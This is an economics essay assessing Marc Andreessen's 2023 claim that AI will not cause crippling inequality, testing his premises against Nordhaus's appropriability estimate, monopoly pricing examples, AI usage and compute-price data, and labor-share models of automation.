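# Marc Andreessen's Argument That AI Will Not Cause Crippling Inequality

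## What Andreessen argued in June 2023

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist. He co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois, and later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* names three essays behind his reputation as a public intellectual. The latest, "Why AI Will Save the World", was published by Andreessen Horowitz on 6 June 2023. It is nearly 7,000 words long, according to Guzman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, and a few hundred of those words deal with inequality. Andreessen argues in that passage that AI will not enrich a few owners and leave everyone else with nothing, because whoever owns a technology profits most by selling it to as many people as possible.

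Andreessen has a financial interest in AI and some influence over policy. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) identifies him as a member of the US president's council of advisers on science and technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, reported in August 2026 that his firm had a new fund for chips, data centers and robotics. Three days later, George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, put the firm's latest growth fund at $8.5 billion and said AI was behind most of the trends they hoped to profit from. In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* Lichtenberg (2026) judged a later a16z essay self-interested, because public fear of AI brings regulation and slows sales, but added that this conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong.

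Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster "AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", his term for people who push regulation for private gain. But he also says that motives do not settle the matter and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, which applies to his own arguments too.

### The question he was answering

Andreessen addresses five fears about AI in turn: that it will kill everyone, wreck society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth.

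Andreessen argues that pessimists about jobs commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. In his account, when machines make production cheaper, prices fall and buyers spend the money they save on other things, which creates new work. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete to hire them. If machines did all of today's work, he says, prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would surge, and entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to meet it.

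Andreessen then imagines a reader objecting: "suppose AI does take all the jobs, either for bad or for good." The reader asks whether the owners of AI would then collect all the rewards while regular people get nothing. Andreessen's answer therefore has to work even if his argument about jobs fails, so it cannot rely on wages as anyone's source of income.

### The argument, premise by premise

Andreessen does not number his steps, but they come in a clear order.

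1. *An owner profits most by selling to as many customers as possible.* Keeping a technology to yourself is against your own interest, and the largest market for any product is the whole world, "all 8 billion of us".
2. *So prices fall until everyone has the product.* New technologies often start with big companies and rich buyers, then spread. Andreessen lists electricity, radio, computers, mobile phones and search engines, among others, and points to the free AI that Microsoft and Google were already offering in 2023. On his account sellers cut prices out of greed.
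3. *Competing firms leave customers most of the value.* AI companies "will compete furiously", and so the people who use the technology "capture most of the generated value".

From these he concludes that AI will not cause a ruinous increase in inequality.

The third premise is conditional. Andreessen writes that AI companies will compete this way "assuming they have to function in a free market". He does not define the phrase, but his complaint about regulation earlier in the essay suggests what he means. He describes established firms that welcome new rules because the rules shut out rivals. His example is the big American banks, which grew much larger after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, even though Congress had promoted the law as a cure for banks "too big to fail". If a few AI companies closed their market in the same way, his argument would no longer apply. Presumably the same is true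 if something else kept rivals out, such as the cost of chips, though he does not discuss that case.

Even if the condition is met, Andreessen's conclusion does not follow from his premises. The premises are about who gets a product and on what terms, while the conclusion is about inequality between people. Two more premises would connect them, but he states neither.

4. *Wide access and large benefits to customers keep inequality of income, wealth and power in check.*
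5. *People go on having income to buy with.*

The fourth is not obvious, since a person can benefit greatly from a free chatbot and still own nothing. The fifth requires 8 billion people to have money to spend, but the imaginary reader supposes that they have lost their wages. Falling prices help, because a small income buys a lot when most things are nearly free, but people still need a source of income. The most charitable reading builds on Andreessen's remark that AI leaves its customers "empowered", and holds that someone with cheap AI can earn money by using it to make and sell things.

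Andreessen ends the passage by arguing that inequality is a real problem but that technology is not driving it. He blames the sectors that most resist new technology and in which government intervenes most, namely housing, education and health care. In his view, the real danger is that we will not allow AI to reduce inequality in those sectors. This claim about the causes of today's inequality could be right even if his forecast about the owners of AI were wrong. He has since kept to a similar view. According to the firm's summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he still regards many of the biggest barriers to progress as institutional, including regulation.

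### Access, income, wealth and power

"Inequality" in this debate can refer to access, income, wealth or power, and these can move in different directions. *Access* to a search engine, for example, is nearly equal, because a student and a billionaire can use the same one. *Income* is what a person receives over a year in wages, profits, rents or benefits, and a free search engine changes it little unless the person uses it to earn money. *Wealth* is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts, and far fewer people own shares in the search company than use its product. *Power* is the ability to make decisions that bind or steer other people, such as which sites the search engine shows first.

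The imaginary reader asks about income and wealth, but Andreessen replies mostly about access. In his own example, Tesla, selling cheaper cars to more drivers made Elon Musk the richest man in the world, so wealth became more concentrated even as access spread. The passage does not discuss power. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world" and fears that a small group will decide what it may generate. He is worried about activists, officials and their sympathizers, not owners as such.

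### The economic terms

Economists have names for what Andreessen describes. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor for $20 a month to a parent who would have paid up to $50. The parent's gain of $30 is *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. The company's *marginal cost*, the cost of supplying one more unit or customer, might be $3 in computing. Instead of charging everyone $20, the company might charge buyers different prices according to what each will pay, such as $45 for rich families and $10 for poor ones. This *price discrimination* brings in poor families and takes most of the surplus from rich ones.

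*Appropriability* is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps as profit. If the tutor were worth $100 million to the world and the company kept $5 million, appropriability would be 5 percent. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators keep about 2 percent. In these terms, Andreessen's third premise is that AI will bring large consumer surplus and low appropriability.

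The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to work, and the *capital share* is the part that goes to the owners of assets. If a bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and power, and $60,000 goes to the staff and $40,000 to the owner, its labor share is 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. Capital and labor are *gross substitutes* if accumulating capital raises the capital share, and *gross complements* if accumulating capital lowers that share. If the owner buys more ovens and they need hardly any bakers, the bakery's capital share might rise to 50 percent. If every oven needs a baker, bakers can ask for higher pay, and the capital share might fall to 30 percent. Under *full automation*, machines can do all work, so production no longer needs human labor.

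The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If a tenth of the population received half of all income, and people within each group received equal amounts, it would be 0.4. *Power concentration*, which is harder to measure, means that a few people or organizations gain so much control over others that elections, courts, markets or protests can no longer check it. For example, a general with a robot army would not need soldiers who were willing to fire on a crowd.

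### Andreessen's Marx and Marx's own claim

Andreessen presents the fear that AI will cause crippling inequality as an old Marxist fallacy. According to Andreessen, Karl Marx held that the owners of the means of production would "inevitably steal all societal wealth" from the people who do the work. Andreessen argues that this is wrong because owners gain nothing by keeping a technology to themselves.

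Marx did not assume that the owners of a technology would keep it to themselves. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels described a capitalist class that seeks new markets across the globe and wins them with cheap goods, which is close to Andreessen's first two premises. Marx objected to how the proceeds were divided. In *Capital* (1867), the factory owner pays workers roughly what they need to live on, sells what they make for more than that, and keeps the difference because he owns the factory. Cheaper food and clothing can even help him, since they lower the wage a worker can live on. Marx also allowed that wages might buy more than before while workers fell further behind the owners.

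The owner of a machine can let everyone use it and still keep the income it earns. The owner of a fleet of driverless taxis, for example, wants everybody to ride in them and collects every fare. Andreessen's first two premises rebut the idea that owners would keep the technology to themselves. Only the third addresses the income: if rival fleets force prices down to cost, the owner has little left to keep. The enormous rise in pay in industrial countries since Marx's day supports Andreessen, because it is strong evidence against the view that owners take everything. But owners' share of income can grow even while pay rises, and pay rose in economies that needed workers.

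### Before and after the essay

Nine years earlier, Andreessen had used Marx's vocabulary himself. In a June 2014 blog post, he wrote that smartphones with an internet connection had given everyone "the means of production", a passage that Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* quotes at length. In tweets on the same theme, Andreessen (2014) imagined a world in which machines provide housing, energy, health care, food and transportation for free. He also called for better access to education, free markets and "a vigorous social safety net", which he expected economic growth to make easily affordable. The 2023 passage on inequality includes nothing like the safety net. This omission weakens the argument, because a safety net would satisfy the fifth premise directly by giving people an income whether or not anyone hires them.

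Replies to Andreessen's 2014 blog post focused on ownership. mathbabe's *Marc Andreessen and Al3x Payne* (2014) presented the post alongside an open letter from the technologist Alex Payne, which also appeared as Jacobin's *Atlas Smug* (2014). Payne argued that a smartphone is not the means of production, because Apple owns the software, the patents and the app market, and can refuse an app or change the terms whenever it likes. He said Andreessen had left out "the essential question: who owns the robots?" Payne welcomed the safety net but denied that technology alone would produce one; people would have to choose to pay for it. Mother Jones made much the same case and added that American productivity had risen far faster than workers' pay. These replies predate the 2023 essay, but their objection also applies to its fourth premise.

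Since 2023 Andreessen and his partners have kept the conclusion but changed some of the supporting claims. He repeated the argument almost unchanged in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In its November 2025 blurb for *How Marc Andreessen Actually Uses AI* (Andreessen and Halperin, 2025), the firm wrote that half a billion people had the world's best AI within reach on their phones, which fits the second premise well. It also asked why most of them use it to write emails while only some build empires. George and Raghuram, writing for founders, call technology "so unevenly diffused in the economy" and treat that as a reason to invest.

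His tone on prices has changed more. In 2023 he argued that makers would drive prices down until everyone on the planet could afford the technology. In a January 2026 episode of The a16z Show, going by the quotations published with the transcript, he called higher prices "often good for the customer" because they let the seller improve the product faster. Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* (2026), the firm's page for the episode, mentions both falling model costs and a move to pricing by value. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may charge more for its best model while last year's gets cheap.

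The narrator who opens the a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026) puts a number on the third premise, saying that users get close to 99 percent of AI's economic value. Andreessen himself calls the fear of labor displacement "100% incorrect". His partner Anish Acharya has addressed the free-market condition. According to 凤凰网's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”，大家不必过度担忧* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, Acharya counts about 20 influential players at each layer of the AI industry and dismisses talk of a "permanent underclass" as a dark fantasy.

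Another partner, George (2026), argues in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that if AI makes some people "fantastically wealthy" and leaves the rest behind, the wealthy will have to spend their money somewhere, and that their spending will create whole new service industries, as he says it did before, with rising median wages. Andreessen expects customers to get most of the value, whereas George's argument allows for fortunes of any size, with other people earning a living by serving those who hold them. This helps support the fifth premise, as long as the rich still want things that machines cannot supply, but it gives no reason to expect wealth to be any less unequal.

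## Do owners profit most by selling to everyone?

Suppose 100 people might buy an AI product. The most each would pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100, so the product is worth $5,000 to all of them together. Serving one more customer costs the seller nothing. A monopolist who has to charge everyone the same price earns the most at $50, when 50 people buy and revenue is $2,500. Revenue would fall to $2,400 at $60, because only 40 people would buy, and also at $40, because the 60 buyers would each pay less. At $50, the buyers get $1,250 of consumer surplus in total, and the other 50 people go without the product even though serving them would cost nothing.

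The same 100 people fare very differently in other markets:

| Market | Price | People served | Owner earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, one price | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Monopoly, three prices | $75, $50 or $25 | 75 | $3,750 | about $940 |
| Monopoly, perfect price discrimination | whatever each person will pay | 100 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Competition | $0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 |

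Andreessen's first premise is false for the one-price monopolist, who earns most by leaving out half the market. It is true for a monopolist who knows exactly what each person will pay, but then buyers gain nothing. Under competition, everyone also gets the product, but buyers keep the whole $5,000. So universal access does not determine who gets the value. The three-price case is probably closest to how software companies sell. It reaches 25 more people than a single price does, but leaves buyers as a group with a smaller gain.

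The premise is more plausible when buyers value a product about equally. If all 100 people would pay between $40 and $60, a one-price monopolist would charge $40 and sell to all of them. But what people can afford to pay for AI differs enormously across "all 8 billion of us", so a single world price would exclude many people.

If competition drives the price to zero, no firm recovers what it spent on developing the product. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few major technology firms can afford to train the models underlying AI agents. If losses drive out the weaker firms, the remaining ones can raise prices, so Andreessen's argument depends on rivals surviving years of competing "furiously".

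### Nordhaus's 2 percent

The best evidence for the third premise is historical. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of innovation in the US nonfarm economy between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

His model starts with an innovation that cuts the cost of making something. Say a new machine lowers the cost of a chair from $100 to $80. The innovator keeps a fraction α of the $20 saving, so the new price is

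P = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where C₀ is the old cost and C₁ the new one. If α is 7 percent, the chair sells for $81.40. The innovator's fraction then shrinks, as patents expire and rivals copy the machine or invent a better one. Nordhaus assumes that it decays exponentially at a rate of 20 percent a year. On an innovation that saves $1 million a year, the innovator would collect $70,000 a year at first, about $26,000 after five years and under $10,000 after ten.

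To estimate α, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth. If innovators kept much of the value they created, margins should have been clearly higher when productivity grew fast. They were only a little higher, and in eight versions of the calculation, α was between about 6 and 10 percent. He could not estimate the decay rate from the same data, so he took it from research on how long firms renew their patents. He then combined an α of 7 percent with that decay rate and discounted future profits to get the 2.2 percent. His estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

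Nordhaus also expected innovators in information technology to keep little of the value they create, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. He used this to explain the dot-com bubble. In his example, the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s, close to $6 trillion, made sense only if the companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created. If they kept 7 percent, the justified rise was about $410 billion. This supports Andreessen's argument, but it is awkward for him as a venture capitalist, since a venture fund makes money only from the value that innovators keep.

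The estimate may not apply to AI. It is an average over the whole economy, and NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where nobody can own the new knowledge, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large share. AI could end up near either. Nordhaus also leaves out the normal return on investment and risk, which is a large omission for an industry that needs as much capital as AI. If a company spends $100 billion on data centers and earns an ordinary 10 percent a year on them, its owners receive $10 billion a year that the 2.2 percent does not include.

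The estimate also doesn't measure how the other 97.8 percent is divided among customers. A small share of a huge gain is still a fortune. For example, 2.2 percent of $10 trillion is $220 billion.

Andreessen did not cite Nordhaus in the June 2023 essay, but he did four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that Nordhaus "has shown" that creators of technology capture about 2 percent of its value, and concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The rounding is harmless, since Nordhaus's central figure gives about 44 to 1 and his range is between 29 to 1 and 76 to 1. The bigger problem is that Andreessen turns an average for one country in one period into a rule about technology in general.

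Andreessen then asks who gets more value from a new technology, the one company that makes it or the millions or billions who use it, and answers "QED". Users do get more in total, but inequality depends on what each person gets. Suppose a technology created $10 trillion in value. If a billion customers shared $9.78 trillion of it equally, each would gain $9,780. If 10,000 shareholders split the remaining $220 billion equally, each would gain $22 million.

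### What AI's users get

AI has spread about as fast as Andreessen's second premise would suggest. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story from December 2026, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and just over 100 million of them pay. More than nine in ten therefore use it for free, though most of the world's 8 billion people don't use it.

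Economists have tried to measure what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults who use AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that users would demand an average of $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these amounts by the number of users and by twelve months gives an annual consumer surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raises the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from growth in the number of users, as the value per user fell slightly after March.

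Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with the main AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, about $14 billion, which would leave users with around nine-tenths of the value. The revenue figure is a forecast from mid-2025 and excludes sales to businesses. OpenAI alone took in $20 billion in 2025, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Much of that came from businesses and from abroad, but even counting all of it against the 2025 surplus would leave American users with about 85 percent of the value. That is less than the 99 percent that the a16z Show's narrator gave, but it still strongly supports the third premise at present.

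But the gains are very uneven. The median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. Heavy users account for much of the total value. Income was only weakly linked to how much people valued the tools, and the researchers detected no link with having a college degree. The survey also relied on what people said they would do, and people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

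In an earlier version of the survey, about 42 of every 100 users would have refused $20 to give up AI for a month, about 28 would have refused $150, and about 12 would have refused $400, according to slides by Collis, one of the co-authors. Suppose, unrealistically, that users would pay as much to keep AI as they would refuse to give it up. For every 100 users, a monopolist with one price would then earn about $840 a month at $20, $4,100 at $150 and $4,900 at $400, so it would charge $400 and lose 88 of them. Users would surely pay much less in reality, but when a minority values a product far more than everyone else does, most of the money comes from that minority. AI companies keep offering a cheap version because they have rivals and because they can charge the minority more for a better one.

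### Rivals and premium tiers

AI users seem able to switch products easily. In the March 2026 survey, 81 percent used ChatGPT, 55 percent used Google's Gemini and 19 percent used Claude, and the average person used 2.6 products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different tools valued AI, which suggests that most people see the tools as near substitutes. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI reached a billion users later than planned because rising competition had slowed its growth.

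The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. Sharp and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down, because a seller cannot charge much for a model that customers can get from any company with a server. But Sharp and colleagues note that running such a model well still takes computing power and engineers, so richer users get more out of it.

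The newest and strongest models are a different product, and companies charge more for them. In the manifesto, Andreessen borrows Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke than the one the bum on the corner is drinking, and adds, "Same for the browser, the smartphone, the chatbot." This was already doubtful for chatbots when he wrote it, because OpenAI was selling a better model for $20 a month. By the end of 2024 it also had a $200 plan. At the low end, The Decoder reports a plan for India at around $5 a month. This price discrimination does widen access.

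AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could make the difference between tiers matter more. A person who can afford a hundred good agents has something like a staff, and if two people's agents negotiate with each other, the person with the better agent may gain at the other's expense. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They were not replying to Andreessen, and their argument is so far mostly a forecast.

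OpenAI makes money from free users by showing them advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* says that the advertisements reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in less than 200 days. According to The Decoder, the company plans to earn about $110 billion from free users by 2030. If it succeeds, OpenAI will get a larger share of the value while access stays free.

### The price of computing power

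The pricing example assumed that serving one more customer costs nothing, but every AI answer uses computing power that could have served somebody else. If the seller's chips can serve only 20 of the 100 people, the price rises to $80 even with competition, because exactly 20 people want to buy at that price. The owners of the chips collect $1,600, the buyers keep $200, and 80 people go without. Competition among AI companies does little for customers if the companies all have to bid for the same chips.

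In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "famous fact" that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier. Patel argued that as models get smarter, an hour on the same chip can do more valuable work, so the rental price goes up.

The rental data support only part of this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before. But SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines several kinds of contract, has the H100 at $6.62 in late 2023 and $2.82 in 2026. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price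 of $3.53, well above what renters in its transaction index were paying. So whether the H100 costs more than it did three years ago depends on which prices one compares. But its rental price clearly stopped falling and for a while rose, even though the chip was aging and much better ones were on the market.

The price of a given ability can fall while the rent on a chip rises, because better software gets more work out of each chip. This helps customers who are content with last year's ability, but those who want the best could end up paying more. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, and infers that this large consumer surplus leaves room for rents to rise a long way before customers cut back.

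Much of the money is going to chip suppliers. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites a filing in which Nvidia reported data center revenue of $89 billion for one quarter of 2026, more than double the year before. This is worldwide revenue, not profit, but it is nearly half of what Stanford's researchers estimate American consumers gain from AI in a year. Customers can benefit from the companies that make chatbots while the owners of businesses further up the supply chain benefit even more.

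Past shortages of computing power have ended. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously, because each extra transistor was worth less than the last. Andreessen's second premise will look more plausible than it did in 2026 if chip factories catch up with demand, and less plausible if new uses keep appearing faster than new chips.

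### Keeping the technology and selling the service

In his essay on a16z's website, Andreessen uses Tesla as an example. He asks whether Elon Musk would be richer if he sold cars only to rich people, or if he made them only for himself, and answers no to both questions.

Tesla's record up to 2023 fits Andreessen's argument reasonably well. The company went from an expensive sports car to the Model 3, which it announced in 2016 at $35,000. It sold the car at that price only briefly, in 2019 and 2020, but the cheapest version cost about $37,000 in late 2025, which is considerably less than the 2016 price after adjusting for inflation. Tesla had also been working on a car for about $25,000 but did not release it. In October 2024, Musk told investors that a regular model at that price would be "pointless" because he expected cars to drive themselves. Tesla delivered fewer cars in 2025 than in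 2023, yet its market value rose, largely because of hopes for driverless taxis and robots.

Andreessen's two questions leave out the option of keeping the cars and selling rides. In April 2019, Tesla estimated that a self-driving car would cost less than $38,000 to build and earn about $30,000 a year as a taxi for eleven years. A company that believed those estimates would expect to make more by keeping the car than by selling it for $40,000. That month, Tesla told people leasing a Model 3 that they could not buy it at the end of the lease, because Tesla planned to use the cars in its own ride-hailing network.

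The network was not ready in time. Tesla resold the returned cars and in late 2024 began letting customers buy their leased cars. Musk has also said that Tesla will sell the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, to the public for less than $30,000, and that private owners will be able to rent out their Teslas through the network, with Tesla taking a cut. So his statements support both keeping the cars and selling them, and Tesla has yet to show which is more profitable.

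For some technologies, even selling the service is a mistake. A method for predicting share prices is valuable only while few people use it, because everyone who trades on it moves the price. The hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies closed its most successful fund to outside investors in 1993 and kept it for its own staff. An owner gains more from using a technology than from selling it when buyers would become rivals, or when the owner can use it on a scale that no buyer would pay for.

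An AI company loses nothing by selling a model that helps a student write an essay. It might earn more, though, by keeping a model for its own use if that model can design better AI models or run a business better than the firms now in the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already make a similar distinction in their terms of service. They sell to almost anyone but forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models. Companies must also choose how to use their computing power, because a chip that serves customers cannot do research at the same time. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "very tough trades" over projects that the company had dropped for lack of computing power.

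Still, companies have other reasons for holding models back. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying it had spent the time making the model safer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organizations. It said it did this for security, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and it wanted defenders to have it first. Tunguz thinks a shortage of computing power also played a part. Neither case shows an owner getting richer by withholding a technology, so neither refutes the first premise. But both bear on the second, because most people go without a withheld model whether the company's motive is safety or profit, and if the model is useful enough, the chosen customers can get far ahead before anyone else has it.

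## Does cheap AI for everyone prevent inequality of income and wealth?

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 goes to the owners of assets. The richest tenth of the population receive 10 percent of the wages and 90 percent of the income from assets, or 42 altogether. Everyone else gets 58. Then cheap AI becomes available to all, and the labor share falls to 10 percent. If wages and assets stay divided in the same proportions, the result depends on how much output grows:

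| | Before AI | Output doubles | Output grows 3.2 times | Output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Richest tenth receive | 42 | 164 | about 262 | 820 |
| Everyone else receives | 58 | 36 | about 58 | 180 |
| Richest tenth's share | 42% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If output grows tenfold, everyone outside the richest tenth becomes three times richer, and anyone who cares more about poverty than about inequality should welcome that. But the average income in the richest tenth rises from 6.5 times the average of everyone else to 41 times. If output only doubles, most people end up poorer.

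These figures already allow for falling prices, because they measure output in goods and services, not dollars. Free chatbots would add consumer surplus that the figures don't include, but that would not change who receives the income. So Andreessen's unstated fourth premise, that wide access limits inequality, is false in this economy.

In a 2023 reply to Andreessen in WIRED, Gideon Lichfield wrote that selling Teslas widely had made Elon Musk the richest man in the world, while income inequality in the United States had risen. This example is better evidence about wealth than about income, because Tesla did not cause the rise in income inequality and official income statistics do not count the growth in the value of Musk's shares.

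### When productivity raises wages

Andreessen's argument that better tools raise wages is an example of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon". They criticized this idea in their book *Power and Progress*, published a few weeks before his essay. According to Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, a summary of a lecture by Acemoglu, the two economists think workers share in the gains only if technology makes them more useful and they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the value they add.

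Output per worker can rise without workers becoming more useful. If a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 workers with robots and ships as many boxes as before, output per worker rises tenfold, but the manager has no reason to hire another worker or offer higher wages. Even useful workers need bargaining power to share in the gains. The cotton gin made cotton far more profitable, and slaveholders kept the proceeds. Acemoglu's example of a better outcome is the American car industry, where electrified factories created new tasks and unions won workers a share of the gains. In his account, both the creation of new tasks and union power weakened in the 1980s.

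The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, argues that the history does not support Acemoglu and Johnson. They blame stagnant incomes in early industrial Britain on textile machines that replaced workers. But China and Bangladesh built garment industries on later versions of the same machines, and Chinese wages soared while Bangladeshi incomes have tripled since 1990. Smith also finds how they classify technologies arbitrary. They praise the telegraph for creating new work without showing that it created more jobs for operators than it eliminated for messengers. The garment industries are good evidence that automation need not hold wages down, but they are weaker evidence about AI because those factories still needed millions of workers.

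Joshua Gans, another economist, disputes Acemoglu and Johnson's forecast that AI will bring a lot of "so-so automation", which replaces people but adds little output, like a self-checkout kiosk that works badly. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he argues that adopting AI is so disruptive that firms do it only where the gain is large. He cites programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50 percent. If Gans is correct, the economy is more likely to end up toward the right of the table, where most people gain. But the labor share could still fall, because a very productive machine can replace a worker just as completely as a mediocre one.

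In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel asked his guests about an economy in which AI takes many jobs without creating much new wealth. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch, thought this was possible but only in "a pretty narrow window", because technology that can replace so many people should also make the economy grow fast. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, worried more about gradual job losses, which do not provoke an emergency response from government. American telephone operators, for example, lost their jobs gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many ended up in work that paid less.

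Studies of people who use AI at work offer Andreessen better support. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, cite research in which AI helped novice customer-support agents solve 35 percent more problems in the same time but made no difference to the best agents. They suggest that AI gives everyone the same draft to start from. If a novice produces 10 and an expert 20, and AI adds 10 to each, the expert goes from producing twice as much as the novice to 1.5 times as much.

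But Chen and Meng argue that when skill matters less, more of the value goes to things AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power and distribution networks, which few people own. In their model, overall inequality can rise or fall, and it is more likely to fall if AI becomes a commodity than if it stays proprietary. Andreessen's free-market condition therefore matters for wages as well as prices.

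In a 2019 paper, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguished two ways innovation can lead to inequality. Innovators may earn more than their innovation cost them, and the innovation may also change what other people's labor and assets are worth. Andreessen's argument about competition, and Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value, concern only the innovators' profits. A translator who loses her job to a cheap AI model is just as badly off if the company that built it makes no money. Korinek and Stiglitz showed that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, but a market does not make them do so.

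Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo found in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that automation can also increase inequality by raising the return on capital in the long run. In standard models, the return rises at first, but people then save more and the extra capital brings it back down, so workers eventually collect the gain. In their model, saving responds too weakly to do this, so the return stays higher, large fortunes grow faster, and wages can stagnate while output rises. They concluded that automation could account for part of the rise in American income and wealth inequality.

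### When machines can do all the work

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel published the best-known argument about inequality under full automation. It is not a reply to Andreessen. Patel had agreed with him in 2023, writing that people "grossly overstate" the risk of inequality from AI.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labor have been gross complements. When the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less, much as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, and workers earn more because each has more equipment to use. If owners increase their capital from 1,000 to 1,100 and the return falls from 5 to 4 percent, their income drops from 50 to 44. The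 evidence for this complementarity is strong, at least for the United States. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies.

Full automation would remove this check. If robots can build and operate other robots, another robot stays useful no matter how few people there are. The return on capital might then fall only from 5 to 4.9 percent, and the owners' income would rise from 50 to about 54. As capital kept accumulating, capital's share of income would approach 100 percent.

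Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a formula that makes the switch easy to see. They combine human cognitive work, H, and AI into one input:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω),

where β is the weight on human work and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. If people and AI are each paid according to what they contribute, people's share of the payment for cognitive work is

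βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the quantities of human work and AI start out equal, so people get half the income. If the quantity of AI then grows a hundredfold, people's share rises to 91 percent when ω is −0.5, because AI is useless without them, but falls to 9 percent when ω is 0.5, because AI can do the work alone.

Growiec and colleagues expect most income to eventually go to the owners of chips and robots, because AI software cannot run without hardware. A person can keep buying chips and robots but can sell only their own labor. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high in a fully automated economy, even while making up a tiny share of total income.

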